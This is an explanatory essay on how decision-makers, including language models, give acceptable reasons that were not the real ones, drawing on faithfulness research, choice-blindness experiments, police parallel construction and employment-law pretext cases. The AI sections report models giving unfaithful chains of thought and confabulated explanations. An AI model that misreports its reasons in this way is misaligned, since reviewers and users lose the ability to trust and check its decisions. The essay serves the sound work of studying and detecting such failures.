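# How AI Systems Learn to Give Acceptable Reasons That Were Not the Real Ones, and How Reviewers Can Tell

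## Stated reasons and real reasons

AI systems that make or recommend decisions often give reasons for them, and a reviewer can accept a reason even though something else caused the decision. Suppose a bank uses a language model to screen loan applications. One application shows debts equal to half the applicant's yearly income and mentions that the applicant came to the country as a refugee. The model rejects it and writes that the debt is too high. A loan officer sees nothing wrong with this, since banks do reject people for debt. Then a colleague removes only the mention of the applicant's refugee background and runs the application again, and the model approves the loan. The example is imaginary, but researchers have run language models on similar loan applications.

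A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes by making that prediction over and over. Many current models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and then use both the question and that reasoning as input when producing the answer. The final explanation is the shorter text that the user receives with the answer and that gives reasons for it. After the initial training, developers usually apply reinforcement learning. The model produces many outputs, a scoring procedure (human raters, another model or an automatic check) grades them, and training adjusts the network to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

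### What the terms mean

A *stated reason* is the reason a decision-maker, human or machine, gives for a decision. A *real reason* is a factor that, if changed, would have changed the decision or its probability. In the loan case, the debt is the stated reason and the sentence about the applicant's background is a real one. If the debt made no difference, it was a *decoupled justification*, a stated reason that would justify the decision but did not influence it. Everything in a decoupled justification can be true. The applicant may owe exactly the amount stated, and the bank's policy may permit rejection at that level of debt.

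In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg distinguished an explanation's *plausibility*, which is how convincing it is to people, from its *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the decision. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) uses the same terms. Faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation that names two of the three factors behind a decision is more faithful than one that names none.

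Researchers have no consensus definition of faithfulness, as *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, notes. A complete account of a model's computation would include every numerical value inside the network, which nobody could read, so researchers use stand-ins based on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that the results of these stand-ins can vary across tasks and models. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, calls an explanation faithful only if it reflects the decision process and is also sound reasoning by the standards of the field. By that definition, a loan officer who openly admits to rejecting refugees has given an unfaithful explanation, because the reasoning is bad. It seems better to judge accuracy and soundness separately, and call the officer's explanation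 faithful and the decision unjustified.

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, objects to using plausibility as evidence of faithfulness, which is tempting because plausibility is much easier to measure: one can ask readers. The paper is about models that explain people's decisions, but the objection also applies to models that explain their own. Correct predictions show that a system has captured what gets chosen, and readers' approval shows that it can write a good rationale. A system that combined an accurate predictor with a component that writes persuasive rationales would pass both tests without tracking the reasons for any decision.

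### Motivating and normative reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) sets out a related distinction that philosophers of action draw between normative and motivating reasons. A normative reason counts in favour of an act, and a motivating reason is one for which somebody actually acts. In the encyclopedia's example, a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for it, and may also be the minister's motivating reason. But a corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The obesity argument would be just as good, but it wouldn't be why she acted. A decoupled justification is a normative reason that someone presents as the motivating one.

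A person can also have two good reasons, know about both, and act on only one. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who vacuums early in the morning, knowing that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. Either could be the motive, and listing the person's reasons does not settle which one it was. Donald Davidson built on this point in 1963 to argue that motivating reasons are causes.

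The two terms don't cover every influence on a choice, though. A motivating reason in the strict sense is a consideration in light of which someone acts, and many things influence people without their considering them. Othello's jealousy helps explain why he kills Desdemona, but he acts on the thought that she has been unfaithful. Philosophers therefore add a wider category, explanatory reasons, for whatever explains an act. Whether a language model considers anything in the strict sense is a hard question, but the definition of a real reason doesn't require an answer, because it depends only on what made a difference.

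### Four ways the two come apart

The mildest case is omission, where everything in the explanation is true and relevant but another factor that affected the decision is missing. If the loan model would not have rejected the applicant without both the heavy debt and the sentence about the applicant's background, then "the debt was too high" is true but incomplete. It will mislead a reviewer into thinking that other applicants with the same debt are also rejected.

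A post hoc reason is one that the decision-maker composes after making the decision. It may be right, but many different reasons fit any decision, and someone who already knows the outcome can pick any of them. *Recon* (Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reconstructing the reasoning behind people's actions, gives the example of a café customer who orders orange juice. "I was feeling thirsty" is consistent with the order, but thirst would more likely lead to water, whereas "I like orange juice" explains the choice of juice.

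Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that language models cannot give the real reasons for their answers. When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the model predicts more text without inspecting the earlier computation, so Sarkar concludes that the explanation cannot reflect that computation. This assumes that no information about the earlier computation reaches the later one, which is probably too strong. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, cites experiments in which researchers inserted a concept directly into a model's internal activity. The best models identified the concept about 20% of the time, which suggests that they have some access to that activity, though it is unreliable. A chain of thought differs from an explanation given on request because it comes before the answer and can shape it. But Barez and colleagues describe an "answer-first"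 failure, in which the model settles on an answer early and the reasoning text merely leads up to it.

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered towards a conclusion the reasoner already favours. Unlike post hoc explanation, it happens while the decision is still open, at least nominally, and may affect that decision. For example, a person who wants to reject an applicant looks harder for debts and finds some. There is evidence of something similar in models. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model that could see its own earlier answer tended to stick with it. The effect disappeared when the experimenters told the model that the earlier answer came from a different model. The model then changed its answer in 33.2% of cases with the earlier answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden,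 a difference that was not significant.

In deliberate concealment, the decision-maker knows the real reason and gives another to hide it from the reviewer. Of the four cases, only this one requires an intention to deceive. Omission, post hoc reasons and motivated reasoning can all occur in someone who is trying to be truthful, or in a system with no intentions at all. Someone can also use any of them to conceal, for example by leaving out a factor on purpose. The written explanation may be identical in all four cases, so a reviewer who shows that a stated reason was not the real one has not shown that anybody lied.

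### The counterfactual test and where it fails

To find out whether a factor was a real reason, remove it and see whether the decision changes. The idea comes from the theory of causation, where David Lewis gave it its best-known form in 1973. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), one event causally depends on another if, had the other not occurred, the first would not have occurred either. Lewis later extended this to chancy processes: without the cause, the chance of the effect would have been much lower than it was. Language models usually need the second version, because the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. For the loan file the quantity of interest is

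P(reject | sentence present) − P(reject | sentence removed).

If the model rejects the file in 90 of 100 runs with the sentence and in 20 of 100 without it, the sentence raises the chance of rejection by 70 percentage points.

The test measures how the sentence saying the applicant is a refugee affected the decision, given the credit history she has, so the rest of the file has to stay as it was. Lewis excluded reasoning that goes back to earlier causes and then forward again by another path, such as the argument that if she had not been a refugee, she would have had a longer credit history and would have got the loan for that reason.

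Two factors can affect a decision in several patterns, and how accurate the same stated reason is depends on the pattern. In the table, the model always explains a rejection by citing the debt.

| What the model receives | Only the sentence matters | Both are needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original file | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Sentence removed | Approve | Approve | Reject |
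| Debt lowered | Reject | Approve | Reject |
| Both changed | Approve | Approve | Approve |

If only the sentence affected the decision, the debt is a decoupled justification. If the rejection required both, the debt is a real reason and the fault is leaving out the sentence. If either was enough, the simple test fails. Removing only the sentence doesn't change the decision, and neither does lowering only the debt, so by that test neither factor made a difference, even though the model clearly rejected the applicant because of something in the file. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The standard example is a victim whom several assassins shoot at once. Andreas and Guenther (2022) describe the same problem with two neurons, either of which is enough to make a third fire.

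A bank that checked its model only by deleting the sentence from this file would find no effect and might conclude that the model ignores applicants' backgrounds. But the model would reject the next applicant, who has hardly any debt, because of the same sentence.

Changing both factors together shows that they matter jointly. It also helps to supply each factor alone and see whether the decision comes back. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) proposes checking a cited reason both this way and by removing it. In the right-hand column, each factor alone brings back the rejection, which reveals an influence that removal had missed.

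Even both tests together cannot distinguish an active cause from a backup. Suppose two assassins target the same person, and one holds fire on seeing the other shoot. The one who held fire would otherwise have killed the victim, a situation philosophers call preemption. A loan system might likewise check the debt first and stop there, without using the sentence, and its outputs would still match the right-hand column exactly. Lewis distinguished active causes from backups by looking at the steps between cause and effect, such as the bullet in flight. For a model, this means looking inside the network. Barez and colleagues report that language models often contain several routes to the same answer. A model may recall that 144 is 12 × 12 and also compute the square root, so if a researcher deletes the written step "144 = 12 × 12", the answer is still 12. The deletion shows that the model could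 do without the written step, but not whether it was using that step beforehand.

### Experiments on people

People can misreport their reasons without meaning to deceive. The classic evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson. In one study, presented as a consumer survey in a shop, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. When interviewers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and when they asked directly whether position might have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it.

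In a second study, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later asked them to name, for example, a detergent. Learning the pairs doubled the frequency of target answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers. These reports matched the real influence poorly. For some target words nobody reported an effect, and for others far more students reported one than the pairs could have influenced.

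Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged the limits of their studies. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they were no better than their subjects at predicting which influences would work. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) goes further, arguing that the stocking study has the wrong target because it asks about the causes of a decision, whereas introspection concerns the process of deciding. On this view, a shopper might know how she compared the stockings without knowing why the last pair looked better. This is a fair point about introspection, but it doesn't make the shoppers' explanations good evidence of their real reasons, since the stockings' position made a difference and no shopper mentioned it.

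Another weakness of the stocking result is that it holds only for the group. Some shoppers would have picked the same pair in any position, and nothing identifies them. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, found a way to test individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) immediately, and no more than 26% when every form of detection was counted. Raters who did not know which trials involved a swap found the reasons for the swapped faces just as confident, detailed and emotional as the rest. Some people cited features that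 only the wrong face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, so some trace of that choice had survived. The researchers called the effect choice blindness. In a replication in Singapore, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, participants immediately noticed a similar share of swaps (16.9%).

Researchers now dispute how often people miss the swaps in choice blindness experiments. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) describes a computerised version with 41 people and 328 swapped photographs, in which the researchers also measured pupil size. Participants reported 56.4% of the swaps immediately, and 92.1% when the count includes those they identified after learning of the manipulation. Their pupils also widened at swaps they had not reported at the time. Ten people reported nothing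 during the experiment, and eight of them later said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them anyway, mostly because they thought the swap was part of the procedure. Johansson had told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the original study ruled out reluctance to speak up. The two studies differ enough (no card trick, more swaps, five seconds to look at each picture) that both findings may be correct for their own participants. If Grassi and colleagues are right more generally, many participants knew they were making up their reasons. That would also be a problem for reviewers, because the made-up reasons in the original study read no differently from the sincere ones.

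### What this suggests about models

These experiments show that people can give detailed, confident reasons for a choice without knowing, or without reporting, what produced it. Detail and confidence are therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, whether it comes from a person or a model. The experiments do not show whether models misreport from the same causes as people, or how often models do it.

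Wu repeated the swap with language models. Fifteen models each chose the better of two texts and were then calmly told that they had chosen the other one. Nine accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33% of cases. In a similar task in the same work, 50 human raters missed 91% of swaps. But the models could reread their earlier replies. When Wu removed the reasoning from the record and left only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still objected almost every time.

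Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, replaced the word "the" with an unrelated word while each of 19 open models was writing its answer. In every model the following words became less predictable, a sign that the swap had registered internally. Fewer than 0.1% of the replies stated that a word had been substituted. Replies that did mention the odd word tended to attribute it to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question, and one contained an apology for a slip the model had not made. The test is harsh, since a model has little reason to expect such interference, most of the replies became incoherent, and the largest models were not included. Still, the false explanations are ones a person might give, as one would expect from systems trained on human writing.

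A researcher can apply the counterfactual test to a single applicant's case by running the same file through a model a hundred times with a particular sentence and a hundred times without it. This makes models easier to study than shoppers in one respect, because nobody can erase a shopper's memory and have her choose again with the stockings in a different order.

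## How police build a second account of where evidence came from

Police sometimes learn about a suspect from a source they want to keep secret. They can then use parallel construction, which means finding the same evidence again by an ordinary, lawful route and telling the court only about that route. The second account is often accurate and would justify what the police did, much as the applicant's debt would justify the bank's rejection, but it leaves out the source that led them to the suspect.

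### From a tip to a police report

The version that uses a traffic stop goes like this:

1. An agency comes to suspect someone because of a source it does not want to reveal, such as an intercepted phone call, an informant or a network of cameras.
2. It passes a tip to local police and asks them to find their own grounds for stopping the person's vehicle.
3. An officer follows the vehicle until the driver commits a minor traffic offence, then pulls it over.
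4. The officer looks for lawful grounds to search. A traffic offence is not enough for that, so the officer asks for the driver's consent or calls a drug-sniffing dog.
5. The officer writes a report that begins with the traffic offence, and any later court case starts from that report.

Officers call these "whisper stops" or "wall stops", because they wall off the tip from the public account. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes one from February 2025. A local officer in Kingsville, Texas, pulled over a truck driver for doing 50 mph in a 45 mph zone. The driver worked for a small company that carries parcels to families in Mexico. But the US Border Patrol had asked for the stop, saying that the truck might contain contraband. The officer questioned the driver about his route,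 using data from cameras that record the licence plates of passing vehicles. The driver agreed to a search, and the officers found no contraband, but they arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he had thousands of dollars in cash. His supervisor said the money came from customers. Prosecutors brought no charges and eventually gave up trying to keep the money and the truck.

Nothing suggests that the officer invented the speeding. A supervisor who checked it would find a true and lawful reason for the stop but learn nothing about the Border Patrol's request. The speeding may not have mattered much, because if the driver had kept to 45 mph, the officer could have followed him until he committed another offence. Joel Babb, a sheriff's deputy elsewhere in Texas, testified that under the state's traffic code "there's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for". With so many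 offences available, knowing which one an officer cited does little to explain why the officer chose that driver.

The Kingsville records mentioned the Border Patrol, so the concealment there was incomplete. Other reports are harder to interpret. Babb testified that he typically writes "subsequent to prior knowledge" when another agency has sent him a tip. The phrase is accurate, but a defence lawyer could easily overlook it.

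### The law on motives and on illegal evidence

The US Supreme Court decided in *Whren v. United States* (1996) that an officer's motive does not make a traffic stop unlawful. Plainclothes drug officers in Washington, DC, noticed a truck waiting at a stop sign for an unusually long time. When they turned back towards it, the driver turned without signalling and sped off. The officers caught up and saw a passenger, Michael Whren, holding bags of crack cocaine. The defendants argued that the traffic offences were an excuse, and that judges should ask whether a reasonable officer would have made the stop for those offences alone. The police department's rules supported their argument, because they required plainclothes officers in unmarked cars to leave minor traffic offences to others.

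The justices unanimously rejected that test. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures, and they held that a stop is reasonable if police have probable cause (roughly, good factual grounds) to believe that the driver broke a traffic law. The officers' other motives are irrelevant to that question, although a driver who alleges racial selection can bring a separate claim under the guarantee of equal protection. The rule has some merit, because motives are hard to prove and a test based on what officers usually do would make the same stop lawful in one town and unlawful in the next. The defendants also objected that traffic codes are so broad that police can stop almost anyone. The Court replied that it knew of no principle for deciding when a code had become too broad.

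A judge who applies *Whren* looks for what philosophers call a normative reason for the stop and ignores the motivating one. This is a defensible way to decide whether the stop was lawful, but the judge does not learn why the police stopped the driver.

Another rule gives police a motive to hide the first source. Judges normally exclude evidence that police obtained illegally and any further evidence that the illegal act led to (the "fruit of the poisonous tree"). Human Rights Watch argues that this rule gives the authorities a crucial incentive to obey the law, and that parallel construction could remove that incentive because judges cannot rule on a search they don't know about.

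Police sometimes have both an illegal and a legal route to the same evidence. In *Murray v. United States* (1988), federal agents forced their way into a Boston warehouse without a warrant and saw bales wrapped in burlap. They left, applied for a warrant without mentioning the entry, and returned with it hours later to seize 270 bales of marijuana. The Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that prosecutors could use the marijuana if the second search was independent of the first. It would not be independent if what the agents saw inside had prompted them to seek the warrant or had influenced the magistrate's decision to issue it. The lower court had not clearly found that the agents would have sought a warrant anyway, so the justices sent the case back.

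*Murray* therefore requires the judge to ask what the agents would have done without the illegal entry. This is the counterfactual test for a real reason, which *Whren* rules out. Justice Marshall pointed out in his dissent that officers can say they always meant to get a warrant, and a defendant will rarely be able to show otherwise. A more basic problem is that the judge can only ask the question after learning about the first search, which successful parallel construction hides.

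Some hidden sources are legal. *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (Tau and Burke, 2025) reports that courts have generally upheld the use of plate readers on public roads. In January 2026 a federal judge sided with the city of Norfolk, Virginia, over its network of more than 170 cameras, and the plaintiffs said they would appeal (Institute for Justice, *Hampton Roads Residents Will Appeal Court Decision Upholding Norfolk's License Plate Reader*, 2026). Agencies also conceal lawful methods so they can keep using them. Former officials told Tau and Burke that the Border Patrol had proposed dropping charges rather than reveal where its cameras were.

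### Evidence of the practice

*Dark Side*, a 2018 Human Rights Watch report on parallel construction, draws on records from 95 federal and state criminal cases and on 24 interviews with defence lawyers, current and former officials, and others. Much of the report concerns the Special Operations Division, a unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) that passes tips to other police forces.

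The Intercept's *Welcome to Law Enforcement's "Dark Side"* describes two cases. In 2004, DEA agents who had learned from intercepted calls that a man was transporting drugs staged a traffic accident with a fake drunk driver, then had someone pretend to steal the man's car. Police recovered the car, got a warrant and found the drugs. A judge ruled the ruse unconstitutional, but an appeals court reversed the decision. In the other case, a security camera at a New Mexico bus station recorded a DEA agent illegally searching luggage during a layover. When the passengers returned, the agent asked for consent to search a bag already known to contain methamphetamine. Consent normally makes a search lawful, and without the video the second search would have looked like the only one.

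Human Rights Watch concluded that the practice occurs "frequently and possibly even daily", but 95 cases can't establish a rate. Researchers can study only cases in which something pointed to a hidden source, so they miss those in which police concealed the source completely. The organisation mostly uses cautious wording, such as "may be" and "could be".

For the Associated Press investigation of November 2025, Tau and Burke interviewed eight former officials with direct knowledge of the Border Patrol's plate-reader programme and reviewed thousands of pages of records. Cameras photograph plates across much of the country, and an algorithm flags vehicles whose origin, destination or route looks suspicious. Agents may then pass a tip to local police, who cite something like speeding, window tint or a dangling air freshener as the reason for the stop. The reporters could not find out how the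 algorithm defines an odd route. US Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, replied that it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, under "a stringent, multi-layered policy framework" and the Constitution. It declined to describe specific operations, citing national security.

In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS 'Predictive Policing' Unit is Analyzing Americans' Financial Habits* reported that Border Patrol units were using financial records, as well as travel data, to pick out drivers whom nobody suspected of a specific crime. The Montana Highway Patrol stopped one of these drivers, Kyle Olson, after a tip from Border Patrol. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which records changes in US immigration policy, an agency spokesperson described the work as "intelligence-informed analysis" by its Predictive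 Intelligence Targeting Team.

Police have also left facial recognition software out of their reports. The software compares a picture from a crime scene with a database of photographs and returns the people who look most similar. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) examined records of more than 1,000 investigations in which police in 15 states had used it. Officers often wrote that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means", or credited a witness or another officer. In Coral Springs, Florida, each search result came with a message asking officers not to document the lead. A Louisiana detective swore that "a credible source" had advised looking at Quran Reid, but the source was the software. Reid lived in Atlanta and said he had never been to Louisiana. He spent six days in jail, and the case ended after his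 lawyer noted that Reid had a mole on his face and the man in the picture did not.

In Miami, police ran 2,500 searches over four years in investigations that led to at least 186 arrests, and only 1 in 16 of the people arrested learned that police had used the software. That figure may overstate how often police hid the way they identified a suspect, because in some cases officers already knew who the suspect was and used the software to find a social media page. It is also not a national estimate, since only 30 of the more than 100 departments that the reporters approached supplied arrest records.

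Several departments told the Washington Post that a facial recognition match is only a lead and never the sole basis for an arrest, so they don't have to disclose it. This is the best defence of leaving a source out, and it works if the later evidence is independent, but often it won't be. The software picks people who resemble the culprit, so a witness who then picks the same person out of a set of photographs adds less than a jury would assume. A defence lawyer who doesn't know about the match can't make that argument.

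### The Schott lawsuit

On 16 March 2022, Deputy Babb of the Bexar County Sheriff's Office stopped Alek Schott near San antonio as he drove home to Houston from a work trip. According to Tau and Burke, the Border Patrol had asked for the stop. Its agents knew that Schott had spent the night at a hotel about 80 miles from the Mexican border and had met a female colleague there in the morning. Babb told Schott that he had drifted over the painted line at the edge of the road.

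Schott's lawyers describe the stop in the Institute for Justice's *Texas Sheriff's Deputy Falsifies Traffic Offense to Justify Unwarranted Truck Search*. After about ten minutes of questions, Babb explained that he belonged to a criminal interdiction unit and was really looking for smugglers. Schott refused a search, and Babb called for a dog. The dog jumped up at the truck a split second after its handler gestured upwards. Three officers then searched the truck for nearly 40 minutes and found nothing. Footage from Schott's dashboard camera showed that he had stayed in his lane.

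When Schott complained, the sheriff's office told him to file a lawsuit, according to *Cops used AI surveillance to detain an innocent Texas driver* (Reason, 2026). He sued in 2023, and on 28 September 2026 a federal jury found the county liable. The jury deliberated for about three hours and awarded him $76, according to *Federal Jury Shatters Texas Sheriff's Illegal AI Spying Scheme* (Charles, 2026). *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* (Putman, 2026) reports that the verdict centred on evidence that the traffic offence never happened and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom.

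So the stated reason failed because it was false. If Schott's tyres had crossed the line, the stop itself would probably have been lawful under *Whren* despite the tip, though he could still have challenged the long detention and the search. The Kingsville driver was speeding, so he could not have won by showing that the stated reason was false. The Schott stop is also better evidence about real reasons than the Kingsville one, because Babb stopped a driver who had committed no offence, which suggests that the tip alone was enough.

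The verdict is narrower than some coverage suggests, because a jury decides liability and damages, and only a judge can order a sheriff to change a practice. The Institute for Justice's *Federal Jury Strikes Down Texas Sheriff's Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program* (2026) nevertheless presents the verdict as the end of the county's scheme. The Institute for Justice's *Original Complaint for Declaratory, Injunctive, and Retrospective Relief* (2023) names the county, its sheriff and two deputies as defendants, but not the Border Patrol, so the jury had no claim against the federal programme to decide.

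### How the hidden source came to light

Dashboard camera footage proved that Babb's reason was false but did not show the real one. Schott's lawyers learned about the surveillance through the lawsuit, in which Babb had to testify under oath. He had deleted a WhatsApp group where federal agents and Texas deputies exchanged tips, but the lawyers recovered some of the messages. Tau and Burke obtained more than 70 further pages of the group's chats through a public records request to a Texas county. Federal officials had told local governments in Texas and Arizona to withhold records about the programme, and someone in the group had set messages to delete automatically. Similarly, The Washington Post found the undisclosed matches by comparing police departments' internal records with court files.

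All of this evidence came from outside the official account. Reading the police reports more carefully would not have produced it.

Fruitless searches are a weaker clue. Babb told Schott that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens", which Schott's lawyers took to mean that the deputies usually find nothing. Texas police carried out about 380,000 searches during stops in 2022 and found contraband in fewer than half, according to figures the Institute for Justice cites. If officers keep reporting nervous drivers and dog alerts but finding nothing, those grounds are poor predictors of contraband, and something else may be guiding the choice of drivers. The low success rate doesn't show what that is. Officers could also find contraband often and still misreport their reasons for a stop. One former agent told Tau and Burke that plate-reader patterns led to contraband 85% of the time once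 he had learned what to look for, while a former official in another sector knew of no successes based on the patterns alone. Even if the 85% figure is right, a report that mentions only a broken tail light omits the plate-reader pattern that prompted the stop.

Searches that find nothing also tend to stay out of court. If police search a driver and then release them, there is no criminal case in which a lawyer could demand records, and few people will sue over an hour's delay.

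Most proposals for reform focus on defendants. Human Rights Watch wants Congress to require the government to give defendants complete information about how an investigation began, and suggests that judges consider ordering disclosure when the circumstances point to parallel construction. Prosecutors must already hand over evidence that would help the defence, but courts disagree about whether that covers a facial recognition match. In 2023, a New Jersey appeals court ruled that the defendant Francisco Arteaga was entitled to information about the software that had identified him. The New York police, who had run the search, still refused to provide it, and prosecutors reduced the charges. Colorado law has required disclosure since 2022, and police records from the Colorado city of Arvada show that officers there disclosed every use of the software after that.

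These rules would not have helped Schott, who was never prosecuted. US Senator Markey (2025) asked Customs and Border Protection how many drivers it had flagged, how many flags led to stops or arrests, and how many were wrong. These totals would include people whom police searched and let go. He also asked whether the agency had tested the algorithm's accuracy, and called on it to stop using the system.

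### The same reason from a model

A model's decoupled justification can be true and sufficient, as the speeding in Kingsville was. A loan officer who checks only the debt and the bank's policy is, like a judge applying *Whren*, checking only whether the stated reason is enough to justify the decision, and will not find the sentence about the applicant's background.

The comparison fails on intention, because agents who set up a wall stop know about the tip and decide to leave it out, whereas a model can omit a factor without intending to hide it. The local officer who receives the tip is a closer match. According to Charles, Babb said he knew the man who sent the Schott tip only as "Kiki" and believed that he worked at a federal intelligence centre. An officer in that position could write down everything he knew and still not explain why the police had chosen that driver.

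Parallel construction also requires several people to communicate. A lawyer can recover their messages, and a court can question each of them under oath and compare the answers. When a single model rejects a loan, there are no other participants to question, and its chain of thought may omit the same factor as its final explanation. But the bank can run the same application through the model again, whereas police can't repeat a traffic stop.

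## How employment law tests whether an employer's reason is a pretext

American employers can usually dismiss people for a good reason, a poor one or none at all. But Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids them to dismiss anyone because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, or to punish anyone for complaining about discrimination. A judge in an employment case therefore can't consider only whether the stated reason would justify the decision, as a judge applying *Whren* does. A manager can lawfully sack a cashier because they were late, but not if the manager overlooks lateness in everyone except Black cashiers. In employment law, a pretext is an acceptable stated reason that hides the real one.

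Few employers admit to discriminating, so most employees have only circumstantial evidence. The Supreme Court set out a way to evaluate such evidence in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, applied for a job at an aircraft manufacturer that had laid him off. The company said it rejected him because he had taken part in a protest that blocked the roads to its plant. The Court agreed that a company may refuse to hire someone for that. But it held that Green must have a chance to show that this wasn't the actual reason, for example with evidence that the company had kept or rehired white employees who had done something comparable.

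### One dismissal in three steps

Ahmed Ismael, an Iraqi-born sheriff's deputy in Richmond County, Georgia, complained on 20 September 2021 that a lieutenant had been harassing him because of his race. The lieutenant admitted calling Ismael a terrorist and denied the rest, according to Judge Tjoflat's opinion for the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Ismael v. Roundtree* (2025). Eight days after the complaint, the sheriff signed a report dismissing Ismael. The report cited two trips in a patrol car to another county's sheriff's office, one to ask about vacancies and one for a job interview.

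Under *McDonnell Douglas*, the employee must first make a prima facie case by producing enough evidence to raise a presumption of an unlawful motive. In a discrimination case, the employee usually does this by showing that he or she was qualified, suffered an adverse decision and fared worse than comparable people outside his or her group. Ismael alleged retaliation, so he had to show that he had complained about discrimination, that the employer then acted against him, and that the two were causally connected. The district court found that he had.

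The employer must then give a lawful reason, and the sheriff's office cited the patrol car. This step is easy because the employer has only a burden of production, as the Supreme Court held in *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981). It must present evidence of a lawful reason clearly enough for the employee to answer it, but it needn't persuade anyone that it acted for that reason. Workplace rulebooks give employers violations to cite, much as traffic codes do for police. Ismael had a clean disciplinary record when he complained, and eight days later his superiors had two violations to cite. An employer that gives no reason loses, so employers nearly always give one.

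Finally, the employee can try to show that the reason is a pretext. This was difficult for Ismael because he had made both trips. The district court granted summary judgment against him, which ended his case before trial. Such a ruling is proper only if no reasonable jury could find for Ismael. The court set aside almost all of his evidence because it did not contradict the patrol-car explanation.

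The Eleventh Circuit reversed that ruling in December 2025. Tjoflat wrote that an employer's reason can be "both factually grounded and directly causal" without being the only cause. If it took both the complaint and the trips to get Ismael dismissed, the official explanation is true but incomplete. Ismael sued under Section 1981, a statute on racial discrimination in contracts, which requires him to show that he would have kept his job without the complaint, but not that the patrol car made no difference. The appeals court sent the case back for the district court to reconsider, without deciding whether the sheriff's office had retaliated.

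### When a court disbelieves the reason

Proving that an employer's stated reason is false does not prove what the real reason was. Melvin Hicks, a Black supervisor at a halfway house in Missouri, was fired, supposedly for breaking rules. The trial judge found that this was not the real reason, but also that Hicks had not proved he was fired because of his race, since his boss might have had a personal grudge. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a judge or jury who rejects the employer's explanation may infer discrimination but doesn't have to. Justice Souter objected in dissent that this leaves an employer who gives false evidence better off than one who says nothing.

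Souter was right about the incentive, but the majority's logic is hard to refute. Employers have many motives that are embarrassing but lawful, such as wanting to give the job to a nephew. Proof that the stated reason was not the real one therefore shows that the employer had some other motive, without establishing what it was.

Some lower courts went further and required employees to produce additional evidence of discrimination even after showing that the employer's reason was false. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this in *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000). Roger Reeves, aged 57, had lost his job for supposedly keeping poor attendance records, but he produced evidence that the records were in order. The justices held that a prima facie case plus evidence that the employer's explanation is false can be enough. They reasoned that the employer knows best why it acted, so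 if its explanation fails, discrimination may be the most likely remaining explanation. *Stripping Title VII Down to Its Bare Essentials* (Corbett, 2025) recounts that the justices also criticised the appeals court for discounting a manager's remarks about Reeves's age because the manager had not made them while discussing the dismissal.

### Late reasons, borrowed reasons and honest mistakes

Employers sometimes learn of a good reason for a dismissal only afterwards. A Nashville newspaper company dismissed Christine McKennon, a 62-year-old secretary, and said it was cutting staff. She sued for age discrimination and, under questioning, admitted that she had copied confidential financial documents and taken them home. The company replied that it would have fired her at once if it had known. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner Publishing Co.* (1995), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the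 company could not have acted on something it didn't know, so the copying was no defence, although it did reduce what she could recover. If an employer proves that it would have dismissed the employee for the misconduct alone, she generally can't get the job back, and her back pay stops on the date the employer found out.

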